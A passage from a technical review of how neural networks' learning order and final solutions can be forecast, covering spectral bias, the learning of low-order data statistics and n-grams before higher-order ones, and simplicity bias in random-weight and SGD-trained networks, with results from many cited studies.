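With η = 0.001 and u₀ = 10⁻⁶, a mode with s = 1 rises from 10% to 90% of its final strength between about steps 5,800 and 8,000, while a mode with s = 0.5 does so between about steps 10,900 and 15,300. At step 8,000, when the network has nearly finished learning the stronger mode, the weaker one has reached only 0.6% of its final strength, so extrapolating its curve would fail here too. The formula still gives the timing before training starts, because the singular values come from the data alone.

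Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on a dataset of 32 inputs, each with 1,000 output features. The formula was a good approximation for a linear network with small random initial weights and a reasonable one for a network with tanh activations, though they warn that the tanh result probably depends on the problem. According to Simon and colleagues, later work found that smaller initial weights, greater depth and noisier gradients all strengthen the tendency to learn one mode at a time.

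### Lazy training and feature learning

How far the weights have to move largely determines whether a run will be closer to the smooth decay of the linearised case or to these sudden steps. In the infinitely wide networks that Jacot and colleagues studied, each weight changes negligibly, but together the changes produce a large change in the output. The hidden layers keep responding to each input as they did at the start of training. Researchers call this the lazy regime.

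If the engineer instead scales down the network's output, the weights have to move further to fit the same targets. The hidden units then come to respond to features of the data that matter for the task, which is called the feature-learning or rich regime. Simon and colleagues illustrate the effect of output scale by training a network of 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

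Feature learning makes the linearised forecast unreliable because it changes K during training, so eigenvalues calculated at the start go out of date. It also lets a network learn a staircase function from far fewer examples than a kernel method needs. Simon and colleagues note that linearised models often overestimate how many examples a network needs.

The linearised theory may still be useful for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, since Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to linear. The theory is better treated as a source of hypotheses about the order of learning for image and language models trained from scratch. The kernel also takes a lot of computation, since for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 it has 2.5 billion entries for each pair of output classes.

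### What changes the order

Even in simple settings, the forecast depends on seemingly minor choices such as the activation function. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, analysed a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights learn. With ReLU, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues grows as the fourth power of the number of units. With a suitably scaled "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and is zero everywhere else, the ratio stays bounded, so all frequencies should converge at similar speeds.

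They repeated the experiment with ten sine waves. The ReLU network still had a loss of about 10⁻³ after 80,000 epochs, while the Hat networks reached 10⁻²² after 800. The networks also had different initial weights and learning rates, so the comparison does not isolate the activation function. Initial weights can strongly affect which frequencies a network learns first. The review *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) gives a formula for tanh networks with one hidden layer, in which the influence of frequency k on the gradient contains the factor exp(−|πk/2w|), where w is a first-layer weight. The smaller these weights are, the more the low frequencies dominate the gradient.

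An engineer can also change the order by encoding the inputs differently. Networks that map a pixel's coordinates to its colour tend to produce blurry images. In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) replaced the coordinates with their sines and cosines at many frequencies, and the network then learned fine detail. For one-dimensional signals, they calculated the eigenvalues of the modified kernel in advance and used them to predict accurately how different encodings would affect the loss of a four-layer network with 1,024 units per layer.

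Stronger high frequencies in the encoding always made the training loss fall faster, but the test loss was lowest at an intermediate strength, because the network started to overfit beyond that point. Removing spectral bias therefore speeds up training but can make the network perform worse on new inputs.

The shape of the data affects how easily a network learns high frequencies, because a function's frequency depends on the coordinates used to measure it. Rahaman and colleagues placed 1,000 inputs along a flower-shaped curve in the plane and defined the target as a sum of waves along the curve, with frequencies from 20 to 200. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the high frequencies. A function that varies slowly across the plane can change quickly along a curve that winds back and forth through it. Forecasts based on frequency along the curve would therefore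 overestimate how long the network takes to learn such a function.

Real data are also denser in some places than in others. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, analysed the linearised two-layer network for data on a circle, with a density that is constant within each of several regions. They proved that learning a wave of frequency k takes time proportional to k²/p, where p is the lowest density. Locally, learning speed is proportional to density, so in the time the network needs to learn frequency 1 in a sparse region, it can learn frequency 4 where the data are 16 times as dense.

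In one example, the network took 40 epochs to fit the slow wave where data were sparse, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave where data were dense. If the fast wave had been noise, no single stopping time would have separated it from the signal. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) gives a more general proof that the preference for low frequencies persists when data are unevenly distributed.

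### Measuring the bias in image classifiers

For a function of one or two variables, a practitioner can directly check the order in which a network learns frequencies. Xu and colleagues describe the usual procedure. At intervals during training, the practitioner computes the Fourier transforms of the target and the network's output, sampled at the same points, and plots the relative error at each frequency. If the low-frequency curves fall first, the bias toward low frequencies is present, and the spacing of those curves helps to estimate when the others will fall.

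This is impossible for images, because covering a space with thousands of dimensions would take far too many samples. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) developed two indirect measurements for modern classifiers.

One test extended the noisy-label experiment. The researchers replaced part of each correct label with an equal probability for every class, and varied the size of that part as a wave over the space of images. They trained networks from scratch on these labels, then compared validation loss on clean and noisy labels to see whether the networks had learned the wave. On CIFAR-10, the networks fitted waves of low enough frequency almost immediately, but did not learn waves of high enough frequency at all in 250 epochs. Waves in between could take a long time to appear, and one network started to fit such a wave at about epoch 150.

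The other measurement needs no retraining, so it suits a run that is already under way:

1. Choose two validation images and blend one into the other in small, equal steps, usually giving 50 to 100 images.
2. Record the class probabilities that the network assigns to each blend.
3. Take the Fourier transform of these probabilities along the path, and calculate what share of the total magnitude lies above a chosen frequency.
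4. Average over many pairs, keeping pairs from the same class apart from pairs from different classes, and repeat for later checkpoints.

On CIFAR-10, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used 200 pairs of images from each class and 200 from each combination of two classes. During training, the function's frequency rose between classes and fell within them. Among the six architectures they tested, the more accurate ones had a larger gap between the two frequencies. The gap also grew during training on ImageNet, where they examined ten models, but the within-class frequency fell for some architectures, such as ResNets, and rose for others, such as CoAtNets.

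The low-to-high order held for the noise waves, but this does not mean that a classifier becomes less smooth everywhere as it trains. A forecast for a classifier should specify which region of the input space it covers.

The evidence on network width also conflicts. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that wider classifiers fitted a given high frequency more readily, which means less bias toward low frequencies. Hong and colleagues found that this bias grows with width in shallow ReLU networks. The two studies differ in architecture, task and initial weights, so neither result can safely be assumed to hold in the other's setting. Measuring the bias on a small version of the planned run is better. For text, it isn't clear what frequency should mean, and the order in which networks learn the statistics of the data is a more useful guide.

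### Spectral bias as a working tool

In scientific computing, spectral bias is mostly an obstacle. Researchers train networks to solve partial differential equations, such as those for fluids or electromagnetic waves, with a loss that measures how far the output is from satisfying the equation. Many solutions combine slow and fast variation, and the network learns the fast part late. Classical iterative solvers, by contrast, remove high-frequency errors first. Xu and colleagues conclude that neural solvers still lack the efficiency and reliability of traditional methods, and review ways to shift or rescale high frequencies so that a network can learn them as low ones.

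The differential equation can change which frequencies are learned first. Taking a derivative multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency k by k, so with second derivatives in the loss, an error at frequency 10 violates the equation 100 times as much as an equally large error at frequency 1. This speeds up the learning of high frequencies but can make training unstable. Using a loss with lower-order derivatives makes training more stable but slows the learning of fine detail. Xu and colleagues note that nobody has compared these formulations systematically, so a practitioner still has to check the error at each frequency.

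Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made use of the bias in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*. Conformal field theories describe systems such as materials at a critical point, and their correlators describe how quantities at different points are related. The simplest correlators in the paper are functions G(z) for z between 0 and 1. A symmetry relates G(z) to G(1 − z), but infinitely many functions satisfy it. Ghosh and colleagues trained small networks, with two or three hidden layers, to obey the symmetry and match the correlator at one known point. They also built in the function's behavior near z = 0.

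The networks came within a few percent of the exact or independently calculated correlators in a wide range of theories. The exact correlators are unknown for the three-dimensional Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, so Ghosh and colleagues compared their predictions with other numerical results. They attribute the success to spectral bias. Training leads to an unusually smooth solution, and physical correlators seem to be among the smoothest functions that meet the conditions. ReLU networks, whose outputs have kinks, did worse than networks with smooth activations. A fit with ordinary polynomials also worked in several cases when it suppressed the rapidly varying terms strongly enough, but the right amount varied and was hard to choose without knowing the answer. The method depends on the target being smooth, and Ghosh and colleagues have not proved that physical correlators must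 be smooth.

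## Predicting which statistics of the data are learned first

Neural networks tend to use statistics that involve one or two inputs at a time before those that involve many, a pattern called the distributional simplicity bias. In text, the simpler statistics include how often each word occurs and which words tend to follow which, and in images, they include the average brightness of each pixel. A forecaster can compute the simplest statistics of a dataset before training starts, and can then use the bias to predict the order of learning.

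### Moments and n-grams

A moment of a distribution is the average of a product of inputs, and its order is the number of factors in the product. Consider images with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (black) or 1 (white). Class A is half (0, 0) and half (1, 1), and class B is half (0, 1) and half (1, 0). The first-order moments, the averages of x₁ and x₂, are 1/2 in both classes, so they can't help a classifier. The average of x₁x₂, a second-order moment, is 1/2 in class A and 0 in class B. The covariance, which is this average minus the product of the two means, is 1/4 in A and −1/4 in B.

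With three pixels, two classes can have the same second-order moments as well. Suppose the classes are defined by parity, so that one contains every image with an even number of white pixels and the other every image with an odd number. In both classes, each pixel has mean 1/2 and the product of any two pixels averages 1/4. Only the average of x₁x₂x₃ differs, which is 0 in the even class and 1/4 in the odd class.

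The counterpart in text is the n-gram, a sequence of n tokens. Unigram frequencies measure how often each token occurs, and bigram frequencies how often each pair does. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, proved that such frequencies are moments. Each position in a text can be represented by a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token there. The entry for "good" at position 1 times the entry for "morning" at position 2 is 1 if the text begins "good morning" and 0 otherwise, so the average of this product is the frequency of that pair. In the theorem, n-grams also include tokens with gaps between them. A language model first converts its tokens into vectors, but two collections of text with the same n-gram frequencies up to order k still have the same moments up to order k after the conversion.

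### Training on imitations of real images

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) named the bias in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. They started with a single neuron that divides its inputs into two classes with a straight line. They calculated that the neuron's weights first align with the difference between the class means. The covariances then rotate the line, and fourth-order statistics finally move it toward the position that separates the classes perfectly. The statistics that determine the line's direction change during training, but the line stays straight, so the neuron never learns a more complex function.

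The calculation does not carry over to deep networks, so Refinetti and colleagues ran experiments on them using "clones" of CIFAR-10, synthetic datasets that imitate the real images with increasing accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each clone and on the real images, starting from the same initial weights each time, and tested every trained network on real images.

| Training images | What they reproduce | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real images |
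|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, fitted to each class | Means and covariances only | About 50 |
| Output of simple image generators, one per class | Some higher-order statistics as well | About 1,000 |
| Output of a diffusion model, a better generator | Higher-order statistics more accurately | About 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, then, training on coloured noise with the right means and covariances would have been as useful to the network as training on real photographs. Four other architectures, including a vision transformer, also learned the clones in this order. So did a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which suggests that the effect does not depend on small, independent initial weights.

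The second and third clones are less precise than the first. No distribution has cumulants (moments with the contribution of lower orders removed) that are nonzero up to third or fourth order and zero beyond, so Refinetti and colleagues could not make a clone that stops exactly there. The two generators probably get even the third-order statistics slightly wrong. The accuracy curves still stayed together for so long that Refinetti and colleagues suspect only part of the third-order information matters at that stage.

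### Grafting and deleting statistics

Belrose and colleagues reversed the design by training on real data and testing on altered data. This shows more directly what an ordinary network relies on at each point in training.

They also gave an argument for expecting the order. Treat the loss L as a function of the input, and expand it around the mean input μ as a Taylor series. For a single pixel x, the average loss is

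E[L(x)] = L(μ) + (1/2) L″(μ) E[(x − μ)²] + (1/6) L‴(μ) E[(x − μ)³] + (1/24) L⁗(μ) E[(x − μ)⁴] + …

Each term in the Taylor expansion of the expected loss multiplies a moment of the data by a derivative of the loss and divides by a factorial. If a pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, it always differs from its mean by 0.5, so the second derivative is multiplied by 0.5²/2 = 0.125 and the fourth by 0.5⁴/24, or about 0.0026. With many pixels there are far more high-order moments than low-order ones, but each is smaller, and Belrose and colleagues expect these two effects to roughly cancel. The factorials remain, so high-order terms contribute little at the start of training, provided the derivatives of the untrained network are well behaved.

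Training then changes the derivatives so that they correlate with the moments, and the high-order terms can grow. Belrose and colleagues expect the terms to become important lowest order first, because those terms account for more of the initial loss and are a better target for gradient descent. They present this as an intuition and do not prove it.

If a network uses only statistics up to some order, it should pass two tests:

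- **Grafting.** Edit images of one class so that their low-order statistics match those of another class, while changing the images as little as possible. The network should assign them to the new class. For one pixel with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1 in the old class, and 0.6 and 0.2 in the new one, the edit turns a value of 0.5 into 0.8.
- **Deletion.** Generate images that have the low-order statistics of a class but are otherwise as random as possible. The network should classify them as well as it classifies real images.

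Grafting can look trivial to a person. When a photograph of a Pekinese was edited to match its pixel values to the goldfish class, it still plainly showed a dog, with reddish fur and slightly darker grass.

Belrose and colleagues trained two modern types of image network, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, in several sizes for 65,536 steps. After 1,024 steps on CIFAR-10, the ConvNeXt networks assigned over 40% of the images with grafted means and covariances to the target class. Random guessing would give 10%, and a network that ignored the edit would score far lower because it would name the original class. The effect faded with further training, and by the end the share assigned to the target class had often dropped below 10%.

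The deletion test showed the same order of learning. Accuracy on images with only the first-order statistics peaked earlier, and at a lower level, than accuracy on images that also had the right covariances. Early in training, some networks classified images made of independent random pixels more accurately than real images. Network size had very little effect on any of these accuracy curves.

The dataset mattered more. On MNIST, the effect hardly faded, probably because means and covariances alone already produce recognisable digits. On photographs of house numbers, no network beat chance on the first-order images. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to the variety of colours, fonts and backgrounds, which makes average pixel values a poor guide to the digit. A forecaster should therefore check how well each order of statistics separates the classes before predicting a stage at which the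 network relies on it.

### N-grams in language models

For text, Belrose and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout training. They generated artificial text by sampling each token according to its frequency in the training data (unigram text) or how often it follows the previous token there (bigram text). They then measured each checkpoint's loss on these texts.

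The loss reached a low point between steps 2⁶ and 2⁸ (64 and 256), earlier for unigram text than for bigram text. It then rose until about step 2¹⁰, because a model that has learned some real English predicts "York" after "New", and in unigram text this prediction is usually wrong. The loss then fell again because the models had begun to learn in context, using the earlier part of a passage to infer what kind of text it was. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss at early checkpoints was about the same at every position in a passage, but at later checkpoints it fell from the beginning of the passage to the end. Belrose and colleagues call this evidence correlational, because they did not switch off in-context learning to see whether the loss would still fall.

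The random seed had very little effect on the curves, and model size mattered only late in training, when the smaller models' loss began to rise again. Belrose and colleagues speculate that small models lack the capacity to keep the early n-gram features alongside more sophisticated ones.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed the sequence further, from unigrams to 5-grams, in 1,418 checkpoints. Besides transformers, the architecture of most language models, they included two quite different designs, Mamba and RWKV. They measured the correlation between the probabilities each model gave to words in real sentences and the words' n-gram probabilities. In all three architectures, the correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams.

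They also tried to predict the models' log-probabilities from a weighted sum of the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. At the point where word frequency mattered most, this sum explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share then fell but stayed above half, even for the largest models.

The timing of the stages was less regular than their order. Larger Pythia models went through the stages earlier than smaller ones, but larger models in another family, based on GPT-2, went through them later. Counting training tokens instead of steps did not make the timings more consistent. A forecaster can therefore be confident of the order, but needs an earlier run with a similar setup to predict when each stage will come.

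### Higher orders and image generators

Tables of n-grams quickly become too large to use, so testing still higher orders requires another method. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) made clones of a text dataset with a transformer that uses fixed attention weights and squares its values between layers. A version with n layers can therefore represent interactions among at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, which is 3 tokens for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six.

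They then trained an ordinary BERT-style model, which learns to fill in missing words, on a collection of simple children's stories and tested it on the clones. For about the first 6,000 steps, its loss was the same on all of them. On the 3-token clone, the loss hardly improved after 10,000 steps, and on the 9-token clone it levelled off after about 30,000. On the 33-token clone it was still falling at step 100,000. A small GPT-style model, which predicts the next token, showed the same order. The main weakness of the experiment is that sampling started from real stories and may have left traces of them in the clones.

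The Fourier transform cleanly separates the orders in images, because each wave has an amplitude and a phase, or position. If the image has the same statistics everywhere, as a texture roughly does, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases carry all the higher-order information. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, trained a small network to tell cotton from lace and tested it on images whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. At first the network did about equally well on the original and swapped images, so it was using only the amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped images. Learning amplitudes before phases is separate from spectral bias, since it concerns amplitude and phase at any frequency.

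Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, learn in the same stages. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained one on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 training steps, it removed noise from real images no better than from random images with the same means and covariances.

They also analysed a simplified model with one neuron and d inputs, where the data have two hidden directions. One direction affects the covariance, and SGD finds it with about d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The other shows up only in fourth-order statistics and takes about d³ examples. With 100 inputs, that is about 100 examples for the first and a million for the second. But if the signals along the two directions are correlated and the initial weights have suitable signs, about d examples are enough for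 both. The same thing happens with staircase functions, where learning an easy term helps SGD learn a harder one. The order of a statistic is therefore not enough to predict how long it will take to learn.

### Simplicity or frequency

Biderman and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for all these results. Networks might simply learn whatever patterns occur most often in the training data, and simple patterns might happen to be the common ones, either in nature or because of how people collect data. The two explanations are especially hard to tell apart for n-grams, because every occurrence of "in the house" is also an occurrence of "in the", so no trigram can be more frequent than the bigrams inside it.

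Which of these explanations is correct affects what a developer can do. Adding examples of a complicated pattern should make the model learn it before simpler ones if frequency determines the order, but would help much less if simplicity does.

Frequency cannot be the whole explanation on artificial data. In Bardone and colleagues' model, both hidden directions are present in the data at every step, yet the fourth-order one takes far longer to learn unless the signals are correlated. We cannot infer from this how much frequency and order each contribute in natural data, where they vary together.

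Separating the effects of order and frequency would require an experiment that varies them independently, for example by inserting artificial rules into ordinary text. Under the simplest rules, one marker token would determine the next token. Under others, the next token would depend on three earlier tokens jointly, as in a parity function, so that any one or two of them would give no information about it. Each type of rule would appear at several frequencies, from very rare to common, and knowing a rule would reduce the loss by the same amount each time it applied. If only frequency matters, the model should learn equally common rules at the same time, and a common three-token rule before a rare one-token rule. If only order matters, it should learn all the one-token rules first.

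In the nearest existing experiment, *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of regression tasks. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength in that task. They expect networks to learn features in roughly descending order of utility. For example, a feature of strength 1 in a task that makes up 1% of the data has a utility of 0.01, while a feature of strength 0.1 in a task that makes up 20% has a utility of 0.02, so the weaker feature should be learned first.

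Huang and colleagues also inserted new tasks into the training data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. These results suggest that frequency and simplicity both matter and can compensate for each other. In their regression tasks, however, complexity means the number of features a task needs, and all of those features are visible in second-order statistics, so the result doesn't settle the question for moments and n-grams. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls controlled changes to the training data the strongest kind of evidence about how data statistics shape a model, but notes that their cost makes them uncommon at realistic scale.

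### Late in training

Most of the evidence for a fixed order comes from very early in training. In the Pythia models, which trained for 143,000 steps, the rise in loss on unigram and bigram text ended within the first 1% of the run. In Refinetti and colleagues' networks, means and covariances were a sufficient description of the data for only 50 of about 78,000 training steps.

Some of what a language model learns in this period remains in the finished model. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for the smallest set of weights that would still predict bigrams if all the others were set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough, regardless of the model's size. In the Pythia model with a billion parameters, 0.17% of the weights (not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors) gave predictions that had a 0.96 correlation with true bigram predictions. This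 subnetwork was most compact around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the model as a whole had been closest to bigram behaviour, and it was still there at the end of training. Removing it made the model repeat a single common token, while removing equally many random weights had almost no effect.

Finished models also retain unigram frequencies. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a single direction in the internal activity of finished Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models that encodes how common each token is. In the Pythia checkpoints, this direction formed within a few thousand training steps. A forecaster can therefore expect a finished model to favor common words somewhat. Michaelov and colleagues found that models do give such words more probability than their 5-gram frequencies justify.

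The bias predicts little about the later part of a run. It implies that higher-order statistics are learned later, but not which ones or when, and there are too many to list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion bigrams and 125 trillion trigrams. Belrose and colleagues calculated that a full table of third-order statistics would take up nearly eight terabytes even for colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Most of what people want from a language model also depends on patterns far longer than five tokens. In the last stage that Michaelov and colleagues identified, the largest Pythia models began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks, and word frequency, 5-grams and similarity of meaning explained their predictions least well.

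## Predicting which of many fitting functions the network settles on

Many functions fit the same data, so knowing what a network learns first does not tell a forecaster which function it will end at. Networks tend to end at functions that are simple by some measure, a tendency called simplicity bias. One way to predict the end point is to ignore training at first and ask how often randomly chosen weights would produce each function.

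### Drawing functions at random

Each setting of a network's weights determines the function it computes, and many settings produce the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew random weights many times and counted how often each function appeared.

Their network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and an output of 0 or 1. Seven such inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so a list of 128 outputs describes a function completely, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible lists. The network can express almost all of them. If each were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact, some functions came up again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed a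 formula with no adjustable constants:

P(r) = 1 / (128 · ln 2 · r)

This gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the hundredth most common about 0.01%. Over all functions, the probabilities would span about 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated because ten billion draws can reveal only the most common functions. Drawing the weights from other distributions hardly changed the curve.

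The common functions were also simple. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that prints its list of outputs. A list of 128 zeros has a very short program, while a list of coin flips usually needs one about as long as the list itself. Nobody can compute this quantity in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used an estimate K̃ based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated stretches. A result from algorithmic information theory then limits the probability of a function f:

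P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of about a thousand.

The bound holds because, if the network itself has a short description, a program could in principle work out the probability of every function and give the common ones short names, of about log₂(1/P) bits. A function with probability 1/1,000 would get a name of about 10 bits. A function with no short description therefore can't be common, but a simple function may still be rare.

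Valle Pérez and colleagues also turned these probabilities into a forecast of test error. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. If training picks each fitting function in proportion to its random-draw probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the average error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

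With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, a learner with no preference between labelings has P(U) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the bound on its error is about 50%, no better than guessing. If the network's bias suits the data well enough to raise P(U) to e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound drops to just under 10%. On standard image datasets, the bounds were fairly tight and followed the true error. However, they depend on the assumption about how training picks among the functions that fit.

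### How closely SGD follows the random draw

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each trained network's function by its labels for 100 other images, so there were about 10³⁰ possible functions. They repeated the training a million times from different random weights, stopping each run as soon as the network made no training errors.

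Drawing random weights until some fit 10,000 labels is infeasible, so for the comparison Mingard and colleagues took a million samples from a Gaussian process instead. This statistical model describes random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width.

The 913 functions found in both samples made up 97.70% of the probability for SGD and 99.96% for the Gaussian process. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each case, and a function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Experiments with convolutional networks, film reviews and other optimisers such as Adam gave broadly similar results. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the inductive bias is already present before training, and that SGD behaves roughly like a Bayesian sampler, which draws random functions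 and keeps only those that fit the data.

This kind of forecast gives a distribution over functions, because SGD reaches different functions from different seeds. Agreement within a factor of ten is very close when probabilities range over 30 orders of magnitude, but it is much less useful for telling whether a particular error will occur in 1% of runs or in 10%. The forecast also depends on the approximation used. Functions found with the neural tangent kernel, the linearised model of training, covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability.

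### Guessing without gradients

The Gaussian process models an infinitely wide network, but real networks have finite width. In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues sampled finite networks directly in *Loss landscape is all you need*, using a method called Guess & Check. It draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it classifies all the training examples correctly, and otherwise draws again. They used only 2 to 32 training images from two classes, because each additional example makes a correct guess rarer. Random labels would match all 32 correct labels only once in about four billion attempts.

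The network had over 10,000 weights and could fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. But Guess & Check found networks that did about as well on the test images as those trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that good solutions occupy much more of the weight space than bad ones, so almost any method of finding a fit will probably find a good one.

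They compared guessed networks with trained networks only when the two had similar losses after rescaling the weights, and they acknowledged that SGD would have done much better without this matching.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) argues that the apparent tie came from a poor starting point for SGD. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 are large, so the network's outputs are large too. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss is tiny, the gradients nearly vanish, and SGD stops improving with its decision boundary still close to those images. Guess & Check avoids this problem because rescaling a layer in a ReLU network does not change its classifications.

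With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, networks with guessed weights averaged 82.8% accuracy on test images, and networks trained by SGD from large initial weights averaged 83.6%. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Good solutions must therefore make up a small part of the region of weights that fit the training images, and SGD has a bias of its own toward them.

Peleg and Hein also varied the network's shape. Extra width helped SGD but left guessing mostly unaffected, so they attributed the benefit to SGD. Extra depth harmed both, which they attributed to the architecture. These findings partly differ from theoretical results for matrix factorisation, in which a simplified network recovers a matrix from incomplete measurements. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that greater width makes guessing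 worse, until it does no better than ignoring the training data. They also proved that greater depth improves guessing, which approaches perfect generalisation in the limit, at least for linear networks with suitably normalised weights. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments.

### The amount of data

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that earlier studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. They wanted to test up to 600 training images in ten classes, far too many for guessing to work, so they used networks in which every weight is +1 or −1 and estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy.

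The method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, flips a few weights at a time and tends to reject moves to combinations of accuracies that it has visited often. How common each combination is can be calculated from the penalties needed to equalize the visits. Some runs took three weeks. The table gives SGD's lead over a typical random network that fits all the training images, in percentage points of test accuracy.

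| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

SGD's lead shrank in all six cases between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600 it shrank in three and grew slightly in the other three, so we can't conclude that it eventually disappears. The close match that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images fits the general trend, but their networks and method were different.

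Random sampling therefore looks like a reasonable first approximation when data are plentiful, but not when they are scarce. Pakman and colleagues caution that their small networks with two-valued weights differ from those used in practice. They also object to treating volume as a basic explanation, because whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data, while a network's simplicity bias can be defined without that data.

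### Weakening the bias

A correlation between simple functions and good generalisation does not show that the simplicity bias causes good generalisation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether it does by changing the strength of the bias. Widening the spread of the initial weights in a tanh network weakens the bias, because the randomly initialised network then tends to compute more complex functions. They compared spreads of 1 and 8 in a ten-layer network with seven Boolean inputs, training on 64 of the 128 input combinations and testing on the rest.

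The network with the weaker bias did much worse when the target function was simple, and both networks did badly when it was very complex. Larger initial weights also lowered test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. This preference was still too weak because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions with complexity 100 are together about a thousand times as likely as those with complexity 50. A modest change in the initial weights can therefore change the forecast completely.

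To predict what training would find, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the probability of each level of complexity by the chance that its best functions would fit the training set. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, for example, fits 64 random examples about once in 850 attempts. The predictions closely matched the complexities of the functions that SGD found, for several targets and amounts of data.

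This paper also makes the dispute over SGD easier to assess. It separates the question of why large networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others, and addresses only the first. Guessed networks reached 82.8% accuracy, so the architecture alone can take a network far beyond chance. The training method can raise accuracy to 96.3%. A forecaster comparing two competent models usually cares about differences like the one between these two figures. Mingard and colleagues accept that SGD adds useful biases, probably through feature learning, and think these biases account for much of the recent progress in large models.

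### Trading accuracy for simplicity

Guess & Check requires a perfect fit, which a language model never achieves. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, also covers solutions with different losses. It weights each setting of the parameters by its initial probability times exp(−nℓ), where n is the number of examples and ℓ is the average loss. A region of parameter space can then receive more total weight than another because its loss is lower or because it contains more settings that are almost equally good.

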